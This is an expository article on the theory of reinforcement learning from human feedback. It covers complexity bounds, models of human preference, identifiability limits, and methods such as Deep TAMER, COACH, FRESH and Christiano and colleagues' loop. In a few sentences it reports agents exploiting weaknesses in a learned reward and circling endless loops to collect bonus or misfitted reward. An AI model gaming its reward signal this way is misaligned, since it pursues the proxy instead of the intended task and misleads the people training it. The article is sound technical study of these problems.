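# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in high-dimensional state and action spaces: formulation and theory

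## The learning problem and why large state and action spaces change it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns how to behave from people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program (the "agent") receives a number called a reward after each action and tries to make the total as large as possible over time. The reward is easy to supply for a video game with a score. It is unclear how to write a reward formula for scrambling an egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. In RLHF, people rate the agent's behaviour or compare two examples of it, and the agent infers from their answers what to aim for. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way. The theory concerns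 how much experience and how many human answers an agent needs before its behaviour comes close to the best possible, particularly when there are far too many situations to list.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues introduced independently in 2011. The name RLHF appeared roughly a decade later. Work on dueling bandits, the single-step version of the same problem, is slightly older and goes back to Yue and Joachims in 2009. In a dueling bandit, a learner repeatedly picks two options from a fixed list and sees which one wins. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys this work.

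### The episodic Markov decision process

The standard model of the environment is the episodic Markov decision process. Each episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. At step h the agent is in a state sₕ, one of S possible states, and picks an action aₕ, one of A possible actions. The environment then moves at random to a new state s′, with transition probabilities Pₕ(s′ | s, a) that depend on the current state and action but not on anything earlier (the Markov property). The full sequence of states and actions in an episode is its trajectory, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H). The next episode starts afresh.

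A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action, for each state and step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a reward rₕ(s, a) at each step, and the return r(τ) is the sum of those rewards along the trajectory. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The return is then the number of steps at which the temperature was within that range.

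Two functions do most of the work in the theory. The value function Vₕ^π(s) is the return that the agent can expect from step h onwards if it is in state s and follows π. The Q-function Qₕ^π(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and follows π only afterwards. The Bellman equation ties them together:

Qₕ^π(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + E[Vₕ₊₁^π(s′)]

Here E averages over the next state s′, and the value after the last step is zero, so a learner can compute values backwards from the end of the episode. For the best policy π⋆, the value of a state is the largest Q-value among its actions. A learner that knows Q⋆ can therefore act optimally by taking the action with the largest Q⋆-value at each step. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected return falls short of π⋆'s by at most ε.

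The scale of the return determines how strict a given ε is. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the return can reach H, and ε = 1 may be a small error. If the whole return is between 0 and 1, every policy is within ε = 1 of optimal. Papers use both conventions, and switching between them changes the power of H in a bound.

### When the agent cannot see the reward

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) keeps this setup except for the visible reward. A reward function r⋆ still underlies the rater's judgments, but the agent never observes it. Instead, the agent can show a person two trajectories and receive one bit indicating which is better. The larger the gap in return, the more likely the person is to choose the better trajectory, with the probability usually given by the Bradley–Terry model. The agent must have actually produced both trajectories,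 because people may have trouble judging artificial ones such as random pixels.

The learner loses more than numerical precision. One bit comparing two whole trajectories does not show which of the H steps deserved the credit. Comparisons also do not reveal the absolute level of the reward, because adding the same constant to every reward shifts every return by the same amount. This shift leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but changes the value function. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, give this as one reason why algorithms that estimate values through the Bellman equation do not carry over directly. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing trajectories against one fixed trajectory τ₀ and learning the difference r(τ) − r(τ₀), which comparisons determine. A numerical rating would preserve the level, at least if the rater used the scale consistently.

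Chen and colleagues also note that a person who watches a whole trajectory may judge it in a way that no sum of step-wise rewards reproduces. The best policy may then have to depend on earlier events in the episode, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the current state is enough.

### How large the spaces are

For the thermostat with 60 whole-degree readings and two actions, a table of Q-values has 120 entries per step, and an agent can fill it in by trying each action many times at each reading. Theorists call such problems tabular.

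Both ordinary reinforcement learning and RLHF have been tested on Atari games. The network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) receives the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, because a single screen does not fully show the situation. Its input therefore has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 dimensions, and it chooses among 4 to 18 actions, depending on the game. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the dimension. If every pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^28,224 possible inputs, or roughly 10^8,496. Most are noise that no game would ever display, but the agent is not told in advance which ones matter.

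Text is the other case. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token answer has 100,000^500 = 10^2,500 possibilities. Depending on the formulation, this number describes either the states or the actions. If each token is an action, there are only 100,000 actions per step, but the state is everything written so far, so there are on the order of 10^2,500 possible states. More often, researchers treat the prompt as the state and the entire answer as one action because, as Lambert explains, the answer does not determine the next prompt and gets a single score. The horizon is then H = 1, which makes the problem a "contextual bandit" with 10^2,500 possible actions.

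Classical guarantees are useless at this size. In *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) prove that in the worst case any algorithm needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, with step-wise rewards in [0, 1], even when it observes every reward. If the return is rescaled to [0, 1], the same bound is HSA/ε². For a problem of the thermostat's size with H = 20 and ε = 2, the first formula gives about 240,000 episodes, leaving constants aside. With S = 10^8,496, it gives more than 10^8,496 episodes.

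The H³SA/ε² requirement is a lower bound, so better analysis cannot reduce it. In the construction that proves it, the agent walks down a tree of states. At one leaf, at one particular step, one action raises the chance of reaching a rewarding state from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε/H. The rewarding state pays about H in total, so missing this combination lowers the expected return by about ε. There are about HSA combinations of leaf, step and action to check, and learning about one doesn't help with another. Each takes about H²/ε² trials to distinguish a probability of 1/2 from 1/2 + ε/H, so checking them all takes about H³SA/ε² trials.

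Those problems are hopeless because nothing learned about one state applies to another. In real problems, similar states usually call for similar actions. For example, the best move in a video game barely changes if the ball is one pixel further left. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that in a large space the agent never gets near most states, so it has to generalise from the ones it does visit. The learner therefore picks its estimate from a function class, a restricted set of candidate functions such as linear functions or neural networks, and data about one state then narrow down the estimate for others. In the linear case, the learner describes each state and action by d features φ(s, a) and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, so it has d weights to find however many states there are.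 Jin and colleagues assume that the transitions are also linear in the features. Their algorithm, which still observes a reward in [0, 1] at each step, needs on the order of d³H⁴/ε² episodes up to logarithmic factors, a bound that does not depend on S or A.

This approach relies on an assumption called realizability, which means that the true function lies in the chosen class. For the reward, r⋆ must be a weighted sum of the chosen features or a function that the network can represent. Wang and colleagues assume this, and most of the theory makes a similar assumption. Jin and colleagues also work out what happens to their guarantee when the assumption is slightly false. If the true model is within a distance ζ of a linear one, their bound on the shortfall per episode levels off at about ζdH² as experience grows. This bound is weak for a long horizon even when ζ is small, although the algorithm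 may do better than they can prove.

### Counting episodes, questions and mistakes

There are three common ways to measure the cost of learning. Sample complexity is the number of episodes that the agent needs before it can return an ε-optimal policy with high probability (at least 1 − δ, for some small δ). Query complexity is the number of questions that it puts to people. Regret is the total shortfall along the way:

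Regret(K) = Σₖ [V₁⋆(s₁) − V₁^πₖ(s₁)], summed over episodes k = 1, …, K

Here πₖ is the policy the agent uses in episode k. Regret matters when mistakes during learning hurt someone. A regret bound also gives a bound on sample complexity. If regret grows like C√K, the average shortfall is C/√K, which drops below ε after C²/ε² episodes. The figure of d³H⁴/ε² above comes from a regret bound in this way.

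The definition of regret needs adjusting for comparisons, because the agent runs two policies per episode and both can be bad. Chen and colleagues base each policy's regret on how far the best policy's probability of beating it exceeds one half. Dueling bandits use the same idea, so a learner that has found the best option and keeps comparing it with itself incurs no further regret. The terminology there differs, though. Busa-Fekete and colleagues use "sample complexity" for the number of comparisons, which causes no confusion in a one-step problem where the learner only makes comparisons.

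Over longer horizons, the number of agent interactions and the number of human answers diverge, because simulated episodes are easy to produce and human attention is scarce. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 human comparisons of clips lasting one or two seconds. Their contractors took three to five seconds per answer, so 700 answers took between 35 minutes and an hour. Atari games need thousands of hours of play, too much for anyone to watch, and across the experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Wang and colleagues note that if a person had to answer a question about every sample, the human workload would grow in step with the sample complexity, and training would have to stop and wait for each reply. But an agent with fewer answers makes more mistakes. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu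 and Sun, 2023) studies this trade-off between regret and query complexity.

### Online and offline learning

In online learning, the agent runs its own episodes and can choose what to ask about next. It has to explore by trying behaviour it is unsure about. In offline learning, the agent gets a fixed set of recorded comparisons that it cannot add to. It depends on whoever collected the data, because no method can discover that a behaviour is good if no recorded trajectory resembles it. Language-model training often mixes the two by fitting a reward model to stored comparisons, then using that model to score new text generated by the policy. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons during training improved results and kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

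Offline bounds are the easiest to interpret. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) considers prompts and answers with H = 1, rewards in [0, 1] and a linear reward with d features. If the data cover the behaviour of good policies well enough, a suitably cautious algorithm falls short of the best policy by about √((d + log(1/δ))/N) after N comparisons. Setting this equal to ε and ignoring the small logarithm gives N of order d/ε². Doubling the number of features therefore doubles the number of comparisons needed, while halving the error quadruples it, because the error from averaging noisy answers shrinks only as 1/√N.

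*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives d, the length of the feature vector, as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, 8,192 for LLaMA 70B and 12,288 for GPT-3. With ε = 0.1, d/ε² is 409,600 comparisons for LLaMA 7B and about 1.2 million for GPT-3. At four seconds each, the pace of the contractors who watched robot clips, 409,600 comparisons would take about 455 hours, but reading two long answers takes longer than watching two short clips. These figures are orders of magnitude that leave out an unstated constant factor, so they are too rough for budgeting, but a company could collect comparisons on this scale.

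They also assume, as a simplification that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, that the features stay fixed and training learns only the d weights of the last layer. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, also let the features change while training its reward model. That reward model therefore had far more than d adjustable parameters, and the bound does not cover that case.

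## How a human judgement is modelled

An estimate such as d/ε² comparisons assumes a model of how people produce their answers. The learner receives a number, a tick or a choice, and must infer from it an objective to maximise. How much it can infer depends on what the person was judging and how noisy the answer was.

### What each kind of answer reveals

In early methods, a trainer watched the agent and rated each action as good or bad. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, TAMER (2009) treats this rating as a sample of Q⋆(s, a), the expected return if the agent acts perfectly afterwards. COACH (2017) treats it as a sample of the advantage, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), which measures how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Neither system treats the rating as the reward rₕ(s, a). An agent that added up Q⋆-values as though they were rewards would count the same future reward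 again at every step. If ratings are advantages, a trainer stops praising a good action once the agent always takes it, because its advantage is then zero.

A person can also give one score to a whole trajectory. If this outcome feedback is a number, the usual assumption is that it equals the return r(τ) plus noise. If it is a single good/bad bit, the model needs a link function to turn a score into a probability. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, the probability that a person marks a trajectory as harmless depends on that trajectory's own score, not on the difference between two scores. Raising every score by one would therefore lead people to mark more trajectories as harmless, so these labels provide information about the absolute level of the scores.

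A comparison depends only on the difference between two options. For whole trajectories, the hidden quantity is the difference in return. For short segments, such as the clips that Christiano and colleagues used, it is usually the difference in reward collected during the clip. There are two conventions for single actions. Wang and colleagues assume that the person compares immediate rewards. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses the optimal advantage A⋆ = Q⋆ − V⋆, so the person in effect judges which action leads to the better future. A ranking of several trajectories gives information about several differences in return at once.

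### The Bradley–Terry model

Most of the theory assumes that the difference in return fixes the probability of each answer:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂))

The link function σ increases with the difference and equals 1/2 at zero. In the Bradley–Terry model it is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the returns are 3 and 2, the person picks the better trajectory with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73. A gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95, and each further unit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The unit of reward therefore has a meaning: doubling every return describes a person with the same wishes who makes fewer slips. (Some people's preferences run in circles and fit no return function at all.)

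Returns of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, since a constant added to every return cancels out of the difference. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that, with a single objective, this shift is the only ambiguity the model leaves. The shift is harmless when every episode has H steps, but not when episodes can end early and the learner fits a reward per step. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of an agent that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding two points to every step leaves comparisons between segments of equal length unchanged, but makes staying away from the goal forever the best policy. They suspect that this is partly why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often force all episodes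 to the same length.

The standard model for rankings is Plackett–Luce. The person picks trajectory τ as the best of K with probability proportional to e^(r(τ)), then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. With returns of 3, 2 and 1, the correct order has probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. For K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model. Under Plackett–Luce, comparisons between pairs that don't overlap are independent even within one ranking, so Wang and colleagues can cut the number of questions by a factor of about K, when K is small, by putting many copies of the same two trajectories into one list. They doubt that a real person would judge each copy afresh.

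### Fitting a reward model

Given N comparisons, the learner looks for the reward function r̂ under which the recorded answers were most likely. Let oₙ be 1 if the person chose the first trajectory of pair n and 0 otherwise, and let Δₙ be the difference in return that r̂ predicts for that pair. Maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the loss

L(r̂) = −Σₙ [oₙ log σ(Δₙ) + (1 − oₙ) log(1 − σ(Δₙ))]

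Suppose r̂ predicts that the first trajectory's return is higher by 1, which gives a probability of 0.73 that the person chooses it. If they do, the pair adds −log 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss; otherwise it adds 1.31. A reward model that gives every trajectory the same return has a loss of log 2 = 0.69 per pair, whatever people choose. Gradient descent shifts the predicted difference towards the chosen trajectory. The size of the gradient with respect to that difference equals the probability the model gave to the other trajectory, which is 0.27 if the person chose the first and 0.73 if they chose the second.

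If the reward is linear, r(τ) = w·φ(τ), the loss is convex in the weights w, so every local minimum is a global one. But if the recorded answers never contradict one another, scaling up weights that fit them always makes the answers more likely, so no finite w is the best fit. In *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021), the learner therefore adds a penalty on the size of w and then projects the estimate to within a known bound. Zhan and colleagues extend the method to any function class, including neural networks. The loss is then no longer convex in general, and they prove their guarantees assuming that the learner still finds the best fit.

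### When the answer is nearly certain

The logistic curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. The constant κ, the largest value of 1/σ′(x) over all differences x that can occur, measures how flat it gets. For the logistic link, 1/σ′(x) = eˣ + 2 + e⁻ˣ.

| Difference in return | Probability that the better trajectory wins | 1/σ′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 9.5 |
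| 5 | 0.9933 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 |

κ is about 150 if returns can differ by up to 5, and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to 10. If τ₁ is better than τ₂ by 5, about 6.7 out of 1,000 answers will favour τ₂. If it is better by 6, about 2.5 will. A learner can tell these two cases apart only by how often answers favour τ₂. At a difference of 10, that happens about once in 22,000 answers, so a thousand unanimous answers fit a difference of 10 about as well as a difference of 20. By contrast, a few dozen answers are enough to tell a difference of 0 from a difference of 1.

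For a single pair under the logistic link, measuring a difference to within ε takes on the order of κ/ε² answers in the worst case, by standard statistics. Wang and colleagues' proof requires κ²/ε² because it uses a general inequality that doesn't account for how little near-certain answers vary. Some of the dependence on κ in published bounds may therefore come from how they were proved.

With a logistic link, κ depends strongly on the range of the returns. If returns lie in [0, H], κ grows like e^H and is already about 5 × 10⁸ at H = 20. If returns lie in [0, 1], κ is 5.1, but the same link then describes a much noisier person, who prefers the worst possible trajectory to the best one 27% of the time. To rescale returns from [0, H] to [0, 1] while keeping the person's choice probabilities the same, the link has to become σ(Hx). That divides κ only by H, and since ε also shrinks by a factor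 of H, κ/ε stays the same.

### Cases where no amount of data is enough

A learner often needs to know only that one trajectory is far better than another, not by how much. The amount matters when outcomes depend on chance, because the learner then has to weigh a likely small loss against an unlikely large gain. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that even a learner that knows the environment and every comparison probability exactly may be unable to identify the best policy.

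If a rater never makes mistakes, the link function jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and its slope has no positive lower bound. In the example, the agent chooses between action b, which always leads to state s₂, and action a, which leads to s₁ or s₃ with probability 1/2 each. The rater always prefers s₁ to s₂ and s₂ to s₃. Returns of 0.5, 0 and −1 for the three states are consistent with these answers, and so are returns of 1, 0 and −0.5. Action a has an average return of −0.25 under the first set, so b is better, but +0.25 under the second, so a is better. Repeating the questions doesn't help because the answers never change, whereas mistakes by the rater would let the learner infer the sizes of the differences between returns.

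The second example keeps the noise but leaves the link function unknown. People prefer s₁ to s₂ in 70% of comparisons, s₂ to s₃ in 80% and s₁ to s₃ in 90.3%. The logistic link explains these figures with returns of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A link with slope 1 up to a difference of 0.3 and slope 0.516 beyond it explains them equally well with returns of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Under the first, gambling on s₁ against s₃ beats a certain s₂ if the chance of s₁ is above 62.1%. Under the second, 60% is enough. At 61% the two disagree about the best action. (Wang and colleagues print the chances the other way round, with 39% for s₁, which makes b best under both links. The argument works once the two numbers change places.)

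The second example is much milder than the first. The wrong choice lowers the return by 0.024 under the logistic link, where returns span 2.2, compared with 0.25 out of a span of 1.5 for the rater who never makes a mistake. A link function that is only slightly wrong may do little harm. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) is a later attempt at provable preference-based learning with an unknown link function. Any such guarantee needs an extra assumption, a different kind of question or a weaker goal to avoid Wang and colleagues' example.

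Both examples depend on chance. If the environment is deterministic, the start is fixed and the rater compares whole trajectories, the ranking is enough to identify the best policy, which is the one that produces the top-ranked trajectory. A ranking of shorter segments is not always enough, as Knox and colleagues show with deterministic problems. In one such problem, an agent can leave at once for a reward of −2 or take a detour of two steps. A rater who compares single steps and makes no errors always ranks the exit below a detour step, whether each detour step has a reward of −0.5 or −1.5. Yet the detour is the better route in the first case, with a total of −1, and the worse route in the second, with a total of −3.

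### What people judge in a segment

The model so far assumes that a person judges a segment by the reward collected within it. Knox and colleagues argue that people mostly don't judge this way. In the game where the agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, suppose a person compares two segments of two steps each, one heading towards the goal and the other away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either, although almost anyone would choose the one heading towards the goal.

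Their alternative is that people judge regret, the amount by which the segment falls short of optimal play:

regret = Σₕ [Vₕ⋆(sₕ) − Qₕ⋆(sₕ, aₕ)], summed over the steps of the segment

The clip that heads for the goal has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. Putting the difference into the logistic link gives a probability of 0.98 that the person prefers the first clip. Each term of the regret sum is the negative of the optimal advantage A⋆, so judging a segment by regret is the same as judging it by its total advantage. For two actions in the same state, V⋆ cancels and the person is comparing Q⋆-values.

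In a deterministic environment the intermediate values also cancel, and regret becomes V⋆(start) minus the sum of the collected reward and V⋆(end). Two complete trajectories from the same start then differ in regret by exactly as much as they differ in return, so a theorem about them holds under either account. In a stochastic environment the two accounts can disagree. A winning lottery ticket brings a high return, but buying it was still a bad decision. A person comparing the winner with someone who never bought a ticket will prefer the winner's trajectory if they judge outcomes, and the other if they judge decisions.

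The accounts also differ in what can be learned from the answers. Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge segments by regret, their answers about all possible pairs determine the set of optimal policies, whether or not the answers are noisy. The segments with zero regret rank highest, and they are exactly those made of optimal actions. There is no such guarantee if people judge by summed reward, as the exit example and the constant shift both show. Comparing actions by Q⋆ within each state is also enough to act well, but it doesn't determine the reward, because many reward functions share the same advantages. A learner that knows only the advantages can't work out what to do if the environment changes.

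Comparing actions in the same state also keeps κ small. In a 20-step game with up to one point per step, two trajectories can differ by 20 points. If a single mistake never loses more than 2 points, two actions in the same state differ by at most 2, and κ is 9.5 instead of 5 × 10⁸. Zhan and colleagues' bound for action comparisons therefore depends on the largest advantage rather than the largest return.

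These benefits require more of the rater. To judge regret, a person must know what optimal play looks like, and a chess novice does not. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) replace V⋆ with the person's own belief about what will follow, so a segment is valued at the reward collected plus the value the person expects from its last state. They show that an agent can still infer the person's goals, whatever those beliefs are.

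Knox and colleagues tested which account fits people better by teaching workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van pays $1 or $2 per move depending on the road, earns $50 at its destination and loses $50 if it hits a sheep. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 subjects. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in collected reward, people still tended to prefer the segment in which the van's position had improved more.

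Neither model predicts people well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means it gave the actual answer a probability of about 57%, against 54% for summed reward. Part of the loss is unavoidable because subjects could also answer "same", and any model's loss on that answer is at least 0.69. The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when the learner had only about 18 to 90 answers. With about 180 or more, both models always did, but this was after Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of pairs purely to help the summed-reward model, which without them did worse than a van moving at random.

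These results all come from one small game without chance, whose rewards the subjects had learned beforehand. People's answers also depend on what the experimenter shows and teaches them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed some subjects each segment's summed reward or its regret, and trained others to calculate one of the two. Both interventions moved answers significantly towards the preference model based on that quantity. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. Training in summed reward carried over to a new game, but training in regret did not, probably because regret was too tiring to work out. An experimenter can thus make people's answers fit a preference model better, but a better fit did not always produce better reward models. Those learned from people trained on summed reward performed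 comparatively poorly.

If people judge regret but the learner fits summed reward, the fitted "reward" is actually the optimal advantage, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. With a perfect fit this is harmless. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, so no policy can total more than zero, and the policies that reach zero are those that are optimal under the true reward. Learning is even faster, because the immediate reward already shows which action is best. With an imperfect fit, the best action's fitted reward can be slightly above or below zero in some states. If the agent can then gain reward by going round a loop, it will never finish its task. If every loop has negative total reward, it will finish even when it should not. The mistake changed the result in 75 of 1,080 simulated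 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total reward predicted whether it helped or hurt.

When a language model gives one answer to one prompt, the two accounts lead to the same training procedure, because there is only one action to judge and V⋆ is the same for both answers. They lead to different procedures in longer conversations, where it matters whether the rater scored the reply itself or where the conversation was heading.

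### Judgements that no sum of step rewards reproduces

The Bradley–Terry model needs a number r(τ) for each trajectory, but that number does not have to be a sum over steps. Pacchiano and colleagues let the features φ(τ) describe the trajectory as a whole. Zhan and colleagues allow any function from trajectories to [0, r_max], and point out that common benchmarks for text generation already score the finished text rather than its individual words. The maximum-likelihood loss is the same whether or not the reward is a sum over steps.

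But the best policy may then need a memory, as Chen and colleagues pointed out. For example, a robot waiter might have an episode of two steps. At the first step, a guest orders tea or coffee, each with probability 1/2. At the second, the robot makes one of the two drinks in the kitchen, and the state is "kitchen" whichever drink the guest ordered. The rater gives 1 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one. A policy that looks only at the current state is right half the time, while one that remembers the order is always right. No step-wise rewards can reproduce this score, because making tea in the kitchen would have to be worth one point more than making coffee if the guest ordered tea, and one point less if the guest ordered coffee.

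Letting a policy depend on the whole history makes the search much larger. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, an ordinary policy has to choose an action for 10 situations at the last step, while a history-dependent policy has to choose one for 20⁴ × 10 = 1.6 million. Pacchiano and colleagues show that only a limited variety of these policies can be optimal for a score that is linear in d features, so the learner has to distinguish far fewer policies than exist. One could also make the history part of the state, which restores the Markov property but greatly increases the number of states. A language model that writes token by token already treats its history as part of the state.

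## Deep learning methods trained on ratings and comparisons

Before 2017, systems that learned from human judgements worked on small problems. Christiano and colleagues describe their closest predecessors as handling a small number of states, or robots with four degrees of freedom, with a reward that was linear in hand-written features. Nobody has a good list of such features for the raw pixels of a video game, so the system has to learn them. A neural network can do this, but it has tens of thousands of adjustable weights or more, and a person supplies a few hundred or a few thousand answers. Much of this section covers ways to train that many weights from so few answers.

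### Deep TAMER

In TAMER (2009), a trainer watches the agent live and rates what it does. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network and tested the new method on the Atari game Bowling. The state is the last two screens, each 160 × 160 grey pixels, or 51,200 numbers in total. The four actions are wait, up, down and bowl.

Ratings train only a small part of the network. The rest is an encoder that compresses each state into 100 numbers, from which a second network can reconstruct the screens. Warnell and colleagues trained the encoder on screens from random play, without ratings, and then froze it. They used the ratings to train a small network on top, with two layers of 16 units and one output per action. Based on those sizes, the small network has about 2,000 weights, compared with 76,035 in the encoder.

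The other difficulty is timing. A person who presses a button is reacting to something that happened a moment ago, and at 20 frames a second it is unclear which frame they meant. Deep TAMER assumes that the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 4 seconds, so each rating h counts towards about 76 recent frames. For each of them, the small network adjusts its predicted rating Ĥ(s, a) to reduce

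w · (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where w is the probability that the trainer meant that frame. Most of the 76 frames had little to do with the rating, so the method has to rely on averaging. Over many throws, idle waiting collects good and bad ratings alike, while a well-aimed release collects mostly good ones. The program also stores every rating and reuses it, making an update every 10 frames although a new rating arrives only about every 25.

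The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted rating, without considering future rewards. This makes sense if trainers rate actions by their long-term consequences, as TAMER assumes, because the best action then has the highest rating. If a trainer rated actions only by their immediate effects, the agent would ignore later consequences.

Nine people each played two games, practised giving ratings for 10 minutes, and then trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving on the order of 1,000 ratings. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. All nine agents at least matched their trainers, and six did better. *FRESH* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports the agents' average score as about 180 points out of a possible 270. Deep reinforcement learning on the game's own score had reached 35 to 70 points after days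 of training, and the original linear TAMER learned nothing useful in 15 minutes.

Bowling suits the method unusually well. Only a few actions per ball matter, and a person can see the pins fall within seconds, whereas the game awards the points for a strike only after the next turn. Random play probably also exposes the encoder to most of what can happen, which would not be true of a game with many levels. Warnell and colleagues tested no other game. Another assumption about feedback delay, which put almost 90% of the weight on the first second, worked less well because trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw.

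### Ratings as advantages and as bonuses

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), which introduced COACH, argues that old ratings don't stay valid, as reusing every stored rating assumes they do. According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), its evidence came from people who watched a series of good, average and bad policies, and whose ratings depended on what they had seen before. For example, a trainer who has just watched ten gutter balls might praise a mediocre throw, and an agent that still learns from that praise an hour later would be learning from an outdated standard.

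If ratings depend on the current policy in this way, they resemble the advantage A^π(s, a), and reinforcement learning already has a use for that quantity. In "actor-critic" methods, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much better than usual each action was. COACH drops the critic and puts the human rating f in its place:

change in the policy's weights ∝ f · ∇ log π(a | s)

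A positive rating makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if every rating equals the advantage exactly. Real ratings are less precise than this. For example, in the deep-network version that Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) built for Minecraft, the trainer can give only −1, 0 or 1, so a rating shows the direction of the change but not its size. Someone again has to guess the delay and tune it. They set it to one step of just over a second, while the original COACH used six steps lasting 0.2 seconds in total.

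COACH and Deep TAMER need a person to watch while the agent learns, which rules out tasks that take thousands of hours of practice. In FRESH, a person instead reviews recorded games, slowed down if necessary, and marks actions and screens as good or bad, so the method doesn't have to estimate the delay between an action and its rating. A network learns to predict these marks, and its predictions determine a bonus added to the game's own reward. The agent gets 0.2 for taking the action with the best predicted rating and 0.1 for reaching a state predicted to be good. Because the agent still receives the game's reward, a rater's mistakes don't necessarily limit how well it learns to play.

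A network makes predictions even for screens unlike any that a person has marked. Xiao and colleagues therefore used an ensemble, a group of predictors trained on different random samples of the same answers. They used ten predictors for actions and ten for states, all sharing their first layers, and gave the agent the bonus only if the spread of the predictions stayed below a threshold. In Bowling, an agent with a single predictor of each kind scored below a human expert, and its scores varied widely between runs. Ten predictors of each kind worked better than five or twenty.

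FRESH started with 500 human ratings in Bowling and 5,000 in Skiing, and collected more during training. It averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21% above a human expert, and −4,400 in Skiing, equal to a human expert. Its Bowling score is hardly better than Deep TAMER's 180, even though FRESH could also learn from the game's score. Skiing is better evidence for combining human feedback with the game's score, because the agent beat a policy based only on the network's output. Bonuses can again lead the agent into endless loops, so Xiao and colleagues added a penalty whenever the screen barely changed.

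### The loop of Christiano and colleagues

Christiano and colleagues did without the game's score, and without a person who watches everything. Their method repeats four steps, which in practice all run at the same time:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program cuts the recordings into short segments.
2. The program shows a person pairs of segments. The person picks the better one, declares a tie, or says that they can't tell.
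3. The program fits reward models to the answers by maximum likelihood.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards.

Once there is a reward model, the agent can practise for millions of steps between questions.

The method trains three reward models, each on its own random resample of the answers, and gives the agent their average. To choose questions, it draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and asks about those on which the three models disagree most. The fit differs from the plain Bradley–Terry model only in assuming that 10% of answers are random, so no difference in reward, however large, predicts an answer with more than 95% certainty. A rater's slip on a pair whose rewards differ by 10 therefore adds only about 3 to the loss instead of 10, and distorts the reward model much less.

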